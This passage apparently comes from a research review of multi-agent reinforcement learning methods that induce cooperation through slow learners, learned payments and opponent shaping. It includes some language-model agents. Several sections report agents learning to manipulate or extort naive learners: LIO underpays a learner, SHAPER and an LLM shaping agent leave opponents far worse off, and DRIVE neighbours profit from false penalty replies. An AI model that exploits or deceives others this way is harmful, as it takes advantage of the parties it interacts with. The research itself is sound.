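All the agents started with random strategies, and in both populations they soon stopped forgiving defections. The outcome then depended on how reliably they still returned cooperation. By this point, most of the fast learners had become defectors. Slow learners that began as strong reciprocators were still willing to return cooperation, because an agent surrounded by defectors seldom meets any and so loses little by being willing to return it.

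Wolfe and Plotkin then exchanged the two populations' learning rates at this point. The population that had started with varied rates still reached cooperation after all its agents switched to the same, sufficiently low rate, and the other population still ended in defection after its agents switched to varied rates. Slow learners therefore made the decisive difference early, by preserving reciprocity through the initial collapse.

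Different learning rates also helped a cooperative population recover. Wolfe and Plotkin started with 250 agents that all played generous tit-for-tat and slightly changed the strategies of a random fraction of them. Every agent returned to almost always reciprocating cooperation in all 500 runs where learning rates varied among agents, while no agent did so in any of the 500 runs with equal rates.

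The effect persists in larger populations. With ten agents, the outcome varied from run to run, while with a thousand it depended almost entirely on the benefit-to-cost ratio and the spread of learning rates. A wider spread allowed cooperation at somewhat lower benefit-to-cost ratios. Small random errors in each update also led a large population with equal learning rates to cooperate, so slow learners are not the only possible source of the effect.

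A designer who controls some of the learners might thus be able to slow their learning instead of holding their behaviour fixed. Wolfe and Plotkin varied the spread of learning rates and not the share of slow agents, so it is unclear how many slow learners the designer would need.

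## Simulations of agents that pay others to cooperate

A steering agent's position matters less if it can pay the learners directly. Most proofs about payments concern an outside payer that follows a rule designed for it. In simulations, researchers have also let agents learn what to pay for and had the players themselves make the payments.

### Why an ordinary learner does not learn to pay

Giving each agent an extra "give reward" action and letting it learn when to use it works badly, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. Suppose an agent pays its partner 2 points for a useful move. The payer loses the points at once, but the partner's policy changes only at its next update, and it may take many updates before the partner behaves differently. An ordinary reinforcement learner judges an action by the rewards that follow in the same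 episode, so it registers a loss and no gain, and it tends to stop paying before the payments have had any effect.

Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) is a method that gives each agent a policy that chooses its moves and a separate neural network, the incentive function, that sets its payments to other agents. The incentive function takes the agent's own observation and the moves the others have just chosen, and outputs a payment to each of them between zero and a fixed cap.

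Training repeats four steps. First, the agents play an episode, in which agent j receives

total reward of j = reward from the game + payments from all other agents.

Second, each recipient updates its policy parameters θ in the usual way, making actions more likely if a high total reward followed them:

new θ_j = θ_j + β × (estimated gradient of j's total reward),

where β is the learning rate. Since the total reward includes payments, the new θ_j depends on η_i, the parameters of agent i's incentive function. Third, the agents play a fresh episode with their updated policies, so that the payer can observe the effect of its earlier payments. Fourth, the payer changes η_i in the direction that increases

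J_i = (i's game reward in the fresh episode) − k × (i's payments in the first episode).

The weight k determines how much the payer cares about the cost. By the chain rule, the gradient of the first term is a sum over all recipients j:

Σ (effect of η_i on the new θ_j) × (effect of the new θ_j on i's game reward).

The first factor measures how a slightly different payment would have changed the recipient's update, and the second measures how much that change would benefit the payer. A payment grows if it moves the recipient towards behaviour that benefits the payer.

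To calculate the first factor, the payer needs information about how the recipient learns. In the basic version, it has access to the recipient's parameters. In a decentralised version, it estimates them from the recipient's moves, but it still needs the recipient's observations and rewards. This version also solved the test game described below, though more slowly.

Yang and colleagues derive the method's behavior exactly for a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. The recipient becomes more likely to cooperate whenever the payment for cooperating exceeds the payment for defecting by more than 1, the cost of cooperating. The payer's updates keep raising the payment for cooperating and lowering the payment for defecting, at a rate proportional to b, the payer's gain when its partner cooperates. Two LIO agents therefore end up cooperating with each other. The proof leaves out the cost of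 paying, and the matching experiment set k to zero, so both results apply to payments that are free to the payer.

### The Escape Room

Yang and colleagues designed a game called Escape Room to test whether agents can learn to pay. In the two-player version, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 point if it pulls the lever or goes to the door when the lever hasn't been pulled, and loses nothing if it stays put. Without payments, selfish agents either stay where they are or both go to the door, and neither earns anything.

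Any payment above 1 solves the problem. If the agent at the door pays 1.1, the agent at the lever ends up with 0.1 instead of the 0 it would get by staying put, and the payer keeps 8.9. Together they earn 9 whatever the payment. In a three-player version, the door opens only if two agents pull the lever, so the best total is 10 − 2 = 8. The payer could afford to give each of them 1.1. At that rate, one payer could afford up to nine lever pullers.

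In 20 runs of each version, groups of only LIO agents came close to these totals of 9 and 8. They also reached the best outcome in a five-player game in which three players had to pull the lever. Ordinary learners never found a cooperative solution. Learners with a "give reward" action sometimes did, but their results varied widely between runs. The gifts were not too small, since Yang and colleagues tried fixed gifts of 1.1, 1.5 and 2 points, all more than the penalty for pulling the lever.

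### When only one agent can pay

Every agent in those groups could pay, so we can't infer much from them about what a single steering agent can do. Yang and colleagues also ran two tests in which one LIO agent faced one naive learner that couldn't pay.

In the first game, the LIO agent could only use the door and the learner could only use the lever. Two ordinary learners failed at this game because the one at the lever learned to do nothing. With the LIO agent as its partner, the learner pulled the lever, and the pair quickly reached a total reward of about 9.

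However, the learner's own average reward ended up slightly below zero, even counting the payments, so it would have done better by doing nothing. Yang and colleagues explain that the learner had learned to pull the lever while payments were high. As it explored less and less, it no longer discovered that staying put had become the better choice, so the payer could pay less than 1 and still get it to pull the lever. A payer that models how a naive learner updates can evidently also exploit it, and Yang and colleagues say that preventing such misuse is an open problem.

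The second test was the prisoner's dilemma. The LIO agent paid the learner to cooperate but defected itself, since nobody was paying it to cooperate. The pair's combined payoff ended near −3, between −4 for mutual defection and −2 for mutual cooperation. The average cooperation rate of about 50% understates the steering effect, because nearly all of the cooperation was the learner's and was induced by the payments. Kolumbus and colleagues derived the same one-sided arrangement for players who pay each other.

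Both tests used pairs, so they leave open what a single payer could achieve in a large population.

### Cleanup

Cleanup is a harder test because agents see only an image of the map and must discover for themselves which behaviour is worth paying for. They earn 1 point for each apple they pick, but apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river. An agent can't pick apples while it cleans the river, so each prefers to let the other do the cleaning.

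Two LIO agents learned to divide the work. One cleaned, and the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. On a small and a larger map, they collected clearly more apples than ordinary learners, which learned to clean but competed for the apples. They also did better than agents with a built-in penalty for inequality, and came close to a pair that a central controller trained to maximise the joint reward. Yang and colleagues ran each method only five times.

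They also tested the harvester's incentive function against scripted partners at several points in training. Up to about episode 35,000, the harvester paid much more for cleaning shots that removed waste than for shots that missed. After episode 40,000, it paid for misses as well. Its real partner hardly ever missed by then, so training did little to maintain the distinction. An agent that has trained with a reliable partner may therefore be easy for a new partner to cheat.

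### An outside payer that looks one step ahead

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) had earlier used a similar calculation for a planning agent, an outside payer that observes the players' moves and hands out rewards or fines. The planning agent tries to increase the sum of the players' original payoffs, whereas a LIO agent tries to increase its own payoff. Both calculate how their payments change each learner's next update and multiply this by the effect of that change on their goal.

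Baumann and colleagues tested the planner with two learners in a prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, a stag hunt, and Chicken (another name for the snowdrift game). Each learner initially cooperated a quarter of the time. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planner off and let the learners continue for another 4,000. The table shows the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

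| Game | Without planner | With planner | After the planner stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted only in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator even without payments. The 53.8% in Chicken is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

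In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner's payments nevertheless fell towards zero while it was active. The payers in the proofs could not have achieved this, because their payments could not be negative. A planner that can impose fines only needs to threaten a fine above 1 for defecting, and it collects no fines as long as nobody defects. The planner learned by itself to reward cooperation while cooperation was rare, then to fine defection once defection had become rare.

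In a variant, the planner could only move points from one player to the other. Mutual cooperation fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in the stag hunt. The stag hunt figure, with its standard deviation of 45 percentage points, is consistent with seven runs that succeeded and three that failed completely. Those three would be failures of learning, because moving slightly more than 1 point from a gatherer to a lone hunter makes hunting the better choice whatever the other player does.

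The planner did much worse when it estimated the effects of its payments from play instead of calculating them exactly. Mutual cooperation reached 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, but was still 96% in the stag hunt. With exact calculation, the planner also succeeded in a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

### Fixed tokens

LIO and the planner both need a model of how each learner updates. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with an exchange called MATE. An agent whose situation is at least as good as it expected sends a token worth x points to its neighbours. If a neighbour is also at least as well off as it expected, counting the token, it replies with another. Otherwise it replies with a penalty, worth −x. Each agent adds to its reward the largest token and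 the lowest reply it receives.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators thank each other and each gains 2x. When a defector exploits a cooperator, the defector sends the cooperator a token and gets a penalty back, so the defector loses x and the cooperator gains x. If x is at least c, cooperating is at least as good as defecting, whichever move the other agent makes.

A token that is too large also works poorly. Phan and colleagues tested five token values, from 0.25 to 4, in Coin, a game in which agents of different colours collect coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. With four agents, only a value of 1 worked well. With larger tokens, one agent often bribed the others to stay away and collected the coins alone. LIO agents showed a similar pattern in the two-player version.

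In Harvest-12, twelve agents pick apples that grow back faster when other apples are left nearby. Token values (x) from 0.5 to 2 worked, but at x = 4 most agents earned more by sending each other tokens for doing nothing than by picking apples. *MEDIATE* (2024), a later variant of MATE, is designed to remove the need to choose the token's value in advance.

### Exchanging reward differences

The right token depends on the size of the game's rewards, which may change during training, for example if a sensor wears out or prices rise. DRIVE, the method in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), replaces the fixed token with a difference between two agents' rewards.

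When an agent's latest outcome is at least as good as it expected, it reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own reward.

If a defector has exploited a cooperator for some time in a prisoner's dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, the defector reports 5. The cooperator's average is −1, so it replies −1 − 5 = −6. The defector ends up with 5 − 6 = −1 and the cooperator with −1 + 6 = 5. The exchange has swapped their payoffs, so the defector gets the payoff for being exploited and the cooperator gets the temptation payoff, which normally goes to a player who exploits a cooperator. Two cooperators still get 4 each and two defectors 0, because their payoffs are equal.

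The next table compares this with a fixed token of 1, before and after all the game's rewards grow tenfold.

| Moves | Original | Token of 1 | DRIVE | Token of 1, rewards × 10 | DRIVE, rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 6 | 4 | 42 | 40 |
| Player cooperates, other defects | −1 | 0 | 5 | −9 | 50 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | 4 | −1 | 49 | −10 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

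Under DRIVE, cooperating is better than defecting at both scales, whichever move the other agent makes. A token of 1 is just enough at the original scale, but at the larger scale defecting is better again (49 versus 42 if the other agent cooperates, and 0 versus −9 if it defects).

The full swap occurs only if the exploitation has lasted long enough for the victim's average to fall to −1. If nobody else reports, a defector that reports its reward always ends up with the average of its worst-off neighbour. After a long period of mutual cooperation, that average is close to 4, so a first defection earns just under 4, almost the same as cooperating. The penalty grows only as the defections continue. Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that one unlucky round doesn't trigger a large penalty. They point out that their proof shows which behaviour earns more reward in the changed game but doesn't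 guarantee that learners will find it.

### Tests with changing rewards

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE, LIO and a fixed token of 1 in the two-agent repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coin with two and four agents, and Harvest-12. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, with every agent in a group using the same method. With constant rewards, DRIVE and the fixed token produced the most cooperation in Harvest-12 and both versions of Coin, and DRIVE did about as well as the best methods in the prisoner's dilemma.

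They then multiplied the rewards by a factor that changed during training. In one test the factor rose steadily to about five, in another it shrank towards zero, in a third it started at ten and rose in steps, and in a fourth it oscillated while shrinking. DRIVE kept its level of cooperation in the first three tests. In the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever the factor came close to zero, which made all moves earn nearly the same, but it recovered afterwards.

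The other two methods often failed to maintain cooperation. The fixed token maintained it only in Harvest-12 with steadily rising rewards, and in some cases agents using the token cooperated less than naive learners. LIO maintained cooperation in Coin with four agents under all four changes but lost much of it in the other games.

LIO learns how much to pay, but it can't pay more than its cap. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cap was 3 and an agent originally gave up 1 in reward by cooperating. Once rewards are ten times as large, the agent gives up 10, and no payment within the cap can make cooperating worthwhile. When rewards rise steadily, the loss from cooperating passes the cap about halfway through training.

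Rescaling each learner's returns to a standard range, as these experiments did, does not solve the problem. Altmann and colleagues explain in a short version of the paper that rescaling cancels a change in scale for a learner that receives no payments. But if the game's rewards grow and the payments don't, the payments still become smaller relative to the rewards.

### When some agents do not take part

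DRIVE relies on agents to report their rewards honestly and accept penalties. Altmann and colleagues analyse theoretically what happens when some don't. In a pair, either agent can cancel the penalty by itself. A defector keeps its 5 points if it sends no report, because it then gets no reply, or if the cooperator doesn't answer its report.

They argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by withholding reports, because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. But in their own list of cases, a defector that doesn't report receives the full temptation payoff, which is 5 with the numbers above, compared with 4 for cooperating. An agent that can choose whether to report therefore still faces the original dilemma. They concede that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never reports.

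One missing reply matters less in larger groups, because the defector adds only the lowest reply it receives. If one agent exploits two others and one victim doesn't reply, the other victim's reply still penalises the defector. For the same reason, the penalty doesn't weaken as the population grows, provided that one badly exploited neighbour replies.

Whether the exchange penalises defectors therefore depends on who communicates with whom. Altmann and colleagues state that it does so exactly when the compliant agents, those that follow the protocol, form a dominating set, meaning that every other agent has at least one compliant neighbour. In a fully connected group, one compliant agent is enough because it is everybody's neighbour. In a ring of twelve, where each agent has two neighbours, four agents must comply, one in every third position.

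The formula they print is stricter than this definition. It requires every agent, including the compliant ones, to have a compliant neighbour, so the compliant agents must form what graph theorists call a total dominating set. In the ring with four compliant agents, none of the four has a compliant neighbour, so any of them could defect without penalty. To meet the formula, the ring needs six compliant agents, in three adjacent pairs with two other agents between pairs. A fully connected group needs two, which is also the number Altmann and colleagues give.

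| Network | Compliant agents needed to cover all others | Needed to cover one another too |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected group | 1 | 2 |
| Ring of 12 | 4 | 6 |

Even the stricter condition is not sufficient, because a defector that doesn't report its reward escapes the penalty however many of its neighbours comply. The condition therefore assumes that everyone reports honestly and some agents merely fail to answer. The compliant neighbour must also be worse off than the defector, or its reply will contain no penalty. These numbers are not critical shares of steering agents, because four DRIVE agents in a ring of twelve cannot steer eight ordinary learners that ignore the exchange.

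LIO has an advantage here because it only makes positive payments. Yang and colleagues assume that recipients can't refuse a payment, but a selfish recipient would seldom have reason to, whereas it would have reason to refuse a penalty.

Phan and colleagues tested partial compliance in simulations with fixed tokens by letting one agent ignore the exchange and learn from its game rewards alone. In Coin with four agents, this reduced cooperation, though it stayed above the level of naive learners. In Harvest-12 it made no difference, perhaps because agents there exchange tokens only with those they can see. Cooperation in Coin also fell when 10% of messages failed, while in Harvest-12 it held up at failure rates of up to 40%. One defector among twelve agents is a mild test, and it doesn't show how many could defect before cooperation breaks down.

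### False reports

A false reply is more damaging than a missing one. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, so a lying neighbour can invent a penalty, though it can't hide one that another neighbour reports honestly. Suppose all agents cooperate and earn 4, and the honest reply to a report of 4 is zero. If one neighbour replies −10, the reporting agent's reward falls to −6, even if every other neighbour replies honestly.

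The liar also profits, because each neighbour subtracts its lowest reply from its own reward, so the invented −10 raises the liar's reward from 4 to 14. The rule doesn't limit the size of the claim. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation and suggest random audits or a different way of combining replies. Using the median reply, for example, would stop a single liar in a large group, but it would also cancel the penalty for a defector that exploits only one neighbour.

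### Who funds the payments

Fixed tokens create new reward because, as Phan and colleagues state, they are not subtracted from the sender's reward. DRIVE adds no reward in a pair, where the cooperator gains the 6 points that the defector loses. With more neighbours, the gains and losses no longer balance. If one defector reports to two victims whose averages are both 6 points below its reward, each victim gains 6 points but the defector loses only 6, so the exchange creates 6 points of new reward.

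In principle, LIO charges agents for the payments they make, with the cost weighted by k. Yang and colleagues found the method sensitive to this weight. If k is too large, the incentive function shrinks to zero before the recipients have time to respond. In Cleanup they set k to one ten-thousandth, so the harvester learned almost as if its payments were free. In Escape Room the cost had full weight, but the incentive function learned from it at a tenth of the usual learning rate. The Escape Room results are better evidence that agents would pay at their own expense, though the choice was easy because a payment of 1.1 brought a gain of 10.

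The welfare figures in these studies are generally sums of the game's own rewards, excluding payments. This gives the right total when payments are transfers between players, because one player's loss is another's gain. However, the total can hide how rewards are divided after payments, as in the Escape Room test, where the naive learner ended up below zero. The total is wrong if paying is wasteful. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) treats the giver's cost and the recipient's gain as separate quantities, so rewarding others adds to welfare only when the gain exceeds the cost. Punishment always directly reduces welfare in this model, because both the punisher and the punished lose.

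Baumann and colleagues' welfare figures leave out the outside planner's payments, which someone has to fund. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner paid an average of 0.77 points per round, while the players' combined payoff rose by almost 4 points by the end of training. In the stag hunt, when the planner had to estimate the effects of its payments, it paid 4.89 points per round, more than the players gained.

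If players have to pay in full, paying others to cooperate can be unprofitable in large groups. In a public goods game with n players and multiplication factor f, getting another player to contribute a coin costs the payer at least 1 − f/n and returns only f/n to the payer. A selfish player therefore gains by paying only if f is greater than n/2. With f = 3, a player in a group of five pays just over 0.4 to gain 0.6 from another player's coin. In a group of ten, it would have to pay at least 0.7 to gain 0.3, although the coin is worth 3 to the group.

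## Simulations of agents that learn to shape other learners

An agent that can't afford payments can still learn to steer its co-players through its own moves. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even in games where everyone can gain. Designers choose a fixed reciprocator's behaviour to make others cooperate, whereas a shaping agent only maximises its own reward. Cooperation is therefore a by-product that appears only where it benefits the shaping agent.

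### Looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known early method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A LOLA agent maximises the return it would get after the other agent's next update, so it changes θ₁ by

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are the two agents' step sizes. The first term is the naive learner's update, which treats θ₂ as fixed. In the second term, η∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a small change in θ₁ would alter the other agent's next step, and ∇₂V₁ measures how much that change would benefit the LOLA agent. Incentive functions rely on the same chain rule, but the LOLA agent adjusts its moves instead of its payments. For example, if the LOLA agent becomes more likely to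 return cooperation, the other agent's next update moves towards cooperating, so the second term favours reciprocity.

Foerster and colleagues simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, and subtracted 2 from every payoff, so mutual cooperation earned −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and their policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98.

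LOLA's calculation requires the other agent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. LOLA agents can estimate the parameters from observed moves, but they then cooperate less. In the Coin game, about 60% of the coins they collected were their own colour, compared with about 80% when they had direct access to the parameters. LOLA also accounts for only one update ahead, while turning a defector into a cooperator may take hundreds of updates.

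### Learning over a whole trial

SHAPER, which Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) present in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, replaces the look-ahead calculation with experience. Training consists of many trials, each of which proceeds as follows:

1. The shaping agent meets a new naive learner and starts with an empty memory.
2. They play an episode of many rounds, after which the learner updates its policy.
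3. The shaping agent keeps its parameters and its memory, and they play the next episode.
4. After the last episode, the shaping agent's parameters change in the direction that raises its total reward over the whole trial.

Under this scheme, the shaping agent can gain more reward overall by giving some up early, if doing so makes the learner more cooperative in later episodes. It doesn't need access to the learner's parameters or update rule, because the learner's changing behaviour reflects both. For the last step, Khan and colleagues used evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered copies of the agent and move its parameters towards those of the copies that received the most reward.

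An agent can use memory within an episode to respond to the learner's latest moves, and memory across episodes to track how the learner is changing. To test memory across episodes, Khan and colleagues had a learner stop updating after two episodes. SHAPER then switched to the strategy that best exploited the learner's frozen policy and averaged −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version that lost its memory between episodes.

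### Who gets the gains

The next table compares three partners for a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Khan and colleagues' score of −2 for mutual defection suggests that they used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues. The table's cooperation rates follow from the payoffs on that assumption.

| Learner's partner | Partner's payoff | Learner's payoff | Partner cooperates | Learner cooperates |
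|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 | 1% | 1% |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.54 | 55% | 63% |
| SHAPER | −0.1 | −2.8 | about 10% | about 100% |

Both shaping agents induce a lot of cooperation, and the total payoff to agent and learner is almost the same with either (−2.82 and −2.9). But LOLA leaves the learner better off than mutual defection would, while SHAPER leaves it worse off.

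A learner that had fully adapted to SHAPER would not accept −2.8, since it could guarantee itself at least −2 by always defecting. The exploitation must therefore depend on the learner's updates lagging behind the shaping agent's behaviour. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of this in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their shaping agent, DUOS, raised a naive learner's cooperation from about half of all rounds to 93% over 50 matches, while its own cooperation fell to 16%. When they repeated the runs with DUOS playing its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so DUOS had to change its behaviour during the run to get the learner to cooperate.

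Shaping can also benefit the learner. Khan and colleagues tested a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma in which agents first collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet. Two naive learners earned 5.6 points each per episode. When a naive learner was paired with SHAPER, the learner earned 21.5 and SHAPER earned 22.4. SHAPER collected most of the coins early in the trial, especially the defect coins, so the learner was left with cooperate coins and found that playing them brought rewards. This kind of steering works by limiting what the learner can do, so it wouldn't be possible in a game where both actions are always available.

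### Varying the number of shaping agents

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) extended this work to groups in *Leading the Pack*. They placed SHAPER agents among naive learners in groups of three, four and five, and each group played one game together. Each trial lasted 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds. The table shows how the group's total reward changed as shaping agents replaced naive learners.

| Game | Cooperators needed | Effect of more shaping agents |
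|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each one adds to the total | Best at about a third of the group, worse when they are the majority |
| Snowdrift | One | Total reward rises |
| Tragedy of the commons | 2 of 3, 3 of 4 or 3 of 5 | No improvement |
| Stag hunt | About half | No improvement |

Shaping agents can make up exactly a third of the group only in the group of three, where a third is one agent. The nearest possible shares are 25% and 50% in a group of four, and 20% and 40% in a group of five. The result therefore means that one or two shaping agents did best, and it doesn't establish a critical share for a large population. Souly and colleagues ran five random seeds for the experiments with a single shaping agent, but they don't report how many they ran for the experiments that vary the number of shaping agents.

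In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses 1 point and gives every other player 2. Suppose that m shaping agents, like the copiers in the public goods game, cooperate as often as the L learners do on average. A learner that cooperates then raises each shaping agent's cooperation by 1/L and gets back 2m/L points. This exceeds the 1 point it loses when m is more than half of L, which means that shaping agents make up more than a third of the group. With one shaping agent in a group of three, learners only break even, and groups of four and five need two shaping agents. SHAPER agents can follow other rules, so the match with the observed peak may be a coincidence.

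Souly and colleagues attribute the decline at higher shares of shaping agents to excessive exploitation of the remaining naive learners. In the extreme case, where all shaping agents defect and all learners cooperate, total reward as a fraction of the maximum possible gain equals the learners' share of the group. This fraction falls from 67% with one shaping agent among three players to 33% with two. The composition effect is negative here because each additional shaping agent replaces a cooperator with a defector.

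The Snowdrift game rewards the same behaviour. One player has to clear the road, and the others benefit whether they help or not. Adding more shaping agents made it easier to settle which naive learner would clear the road, so total reward rose even though the arrangement was just as one-sided.

The stag hunt result is less surprising than it looks, because this version differs from the two-player game, which is usually the easiest to steer. A hunter gives up 3 points and adds 6/n to everyone's payoff if enough others hunt, so in a group of five an extra hunter gives up 3 points to get back 1.2. Hunting is worthwhile only for a player whose absence would make the hunt fail, and everyone else does better by staying at home. The tragedy of the commons has the same structure. In its three-player version, two SHAPER agents divided the roles, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but coordination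 failed in larger groups.

A single shaping agent also lost its advantage as groups grew. With three players, SHAPER exploited its co-players in all four games, and in most games it raised total reward more than LOLA did. With more players, groups containing either kind of agent gradually lost their lead over groups of naive learners. The games generally became harder as players were added, but the five-player commons game was an exception. It needs only three cooperators, the same as the four-player version, and players choosing at random reach that number 50% of the time with five players, compared with 31% with four.

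Souly and colleagues trained the shaping agents in each group together and kept the groups that did best, which helped the agents coordinate. The poor results in the stag hunt and the commons game are more troubling than they first appear, because agents trained separately by independent owners would not have this help.

### When shaping agents meet each other

A LOLA agent assumes its opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong when the opponent is also shaping. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. Foerster and colleagues tried to correct the assumption with an agent that expected its opponent to use LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that a LOLA agent earned against another LOLA agent.

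In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain when two shaping agents cooperate. They first trained agents against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned extortion, reciprocating cooperation just enough to keep the learner cooperating while taking most of the gains. When two such agents then played each other, each one's extortion gave the other a reason to cooperate more, and with further training both learned to cooperate.

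Shaping agents that trained only with each other never escaped mutual defection. Because shaping agents update only after a whole trial, none of them saw a co-player learn during the trial or discovered that its own behavior could affect that learning. Training with a mixture of naive learners and other shaping agents solved the problem. Agents switched from defection to extortion because extortion earned more reward against naive learners, then switched to cooperation because it earned more with other shaping agents.

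The same account explains LOLA's success. LOLA models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current policy. With a short look-ahead, this modeled learner still resembles the actual opponent, which is itself a shaping agent. When Meulemans and colleagues lengthened the look-ahead, the resemblance weakened and two LOLA agents tried to extort each other, with poor results for both.

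Unlike LOLA, the COALA-PG method needs neither the other agents' parameters nor their learning rules, and it avoids the second derivatives in LOLA's formula, which are hard to estimate. It also handles learners that update on a batch of games played in parallel. If a learner averages over 100 games, a single move by the shaping agent affects the update by only about a hundredth, but that update changes the learner's behaviour in all 100 games. COALA-PG credits the move with its effects across the whole batch. Without this correction, the same neural network ended up defecting.

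Meulemans and colleagues also used a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can temporarily freeze each other. The COALA-PG agent got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to attack less. Here too the learners were better off under an unequal division, earning more than they did alongside agents trained by other shaping methods. Shaping agents that met each other shared the cleaning more evenly.

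Two papers from 2026 loosen the conditions further. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) do without separate naive learners. Their agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies drawn at random, without knowing which kind they faced. To do well, an agent had to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it. This left it open to extortion, like a naive learner, though it adapted faster. When both agents pressured each other in this way, they again came to cooperate. The agents defected if the researchers left out the fixed strategies or revealed whom they were playing. The results held across ten seeds and two learning algorithms, one of them standard.

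This suggests that designers may not need to choose a steering agent's behavior carefully, since even random fixed opponents can prepare learners to cooperate with one another. However, the main comparison is between playing half the games against such opponents and playing none, so it doesn't show what share is needed.

Lee and colleagues had shaping methods compete in a tournament and play copies of themselves. SHAPER and M-FOS, the earlier method that SHAPER simplifies, had the two lowest scores against their own copies in Chicken, where both players kept going straight and crashed. Lee and colleagues suspect this happened because the agents had trained only against naive learners. DUOS, which played 40% of its initial training against itself, cooperated with its copies in 93% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. But during those training games, each copy received the average of both players'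 returns. Its cooperation with copies therefore came partly from shared rewards, unlike the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues obtained from selfish agents.

### Shaping among language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the trial scheme to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Their shaping agent and its opponent were copies of a model with about two billion parameters. The opponent updated after every 20-round episode, and the shaping agent updated after every five episodes. Instead of SHAPER's internal memory, the shaping agent had a prompt that listed the last pair of moves and how often each outcome had occurred so far.

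In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive models earned 1 point each per round. A shaping agent earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, averaged over five seeds. The same method raised both players' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96 in the stag hunt, where the shaping agent could not do better than mutual cooperation.

Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed what the shaping agent maximised. When they raised its reward for mutual cooperation above all its other payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, every run ended in mutual cooperation and the naive model earned 2.86. When they gave it the sum of both players' payoffs instead, the incentives favoured the shaping agent cooperating while its opponent defected. Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agent has the same weakness in this game.

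Piche and colleagues took a different route to reciprocity with a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ S A₂(t), where S = Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k) over all earlier rounds k.

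A₂ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term and γ is the discount factor. S measures how well the agent has done recently. Training favours actions that help the partner when the agent has done well, and actions that hurt the partner when it has done badly. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers A₁ by c and raises A₂ by b, leaving aside later effects. The agent therefore learns to cooperate in situations where βγS exceeds c/b.

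Piche and colleagues tested the resulting agents in a negotiation game where two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth more to one of them. Pairs of these agents earned about 42 points each per round, compared with 27.5 for agents with ordinary training. They still took somewhat more than their share from agents that always cooperate, earning 45 points to the cooperators' 37.

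They then froze a trained agent and let a new selfish learner train against it. The learner found no way to exploit the agent and learned to cooperate, whereas the same kind of learner steadily exploited a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning effort. The frozen agent is in effect a reciprocator that was trained rather than given rules by a designer. Training it required access to its partner's rewards, but using it does not. Two of the eight training runs failed and produced greedy agents, so a designer would have to test each agent before using it.

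### Beyond pairs

Researchers have made the least progress in extending these methods to larger groups. The experiments by Meulemans, Weis, Lee, Garcia Segura, Piche and their respective colleagues all use two-player games, even when an agent trains with many partners. In a two-player game, an agent can respond to each partner separately, which Souly and colleagues' agents could not do.

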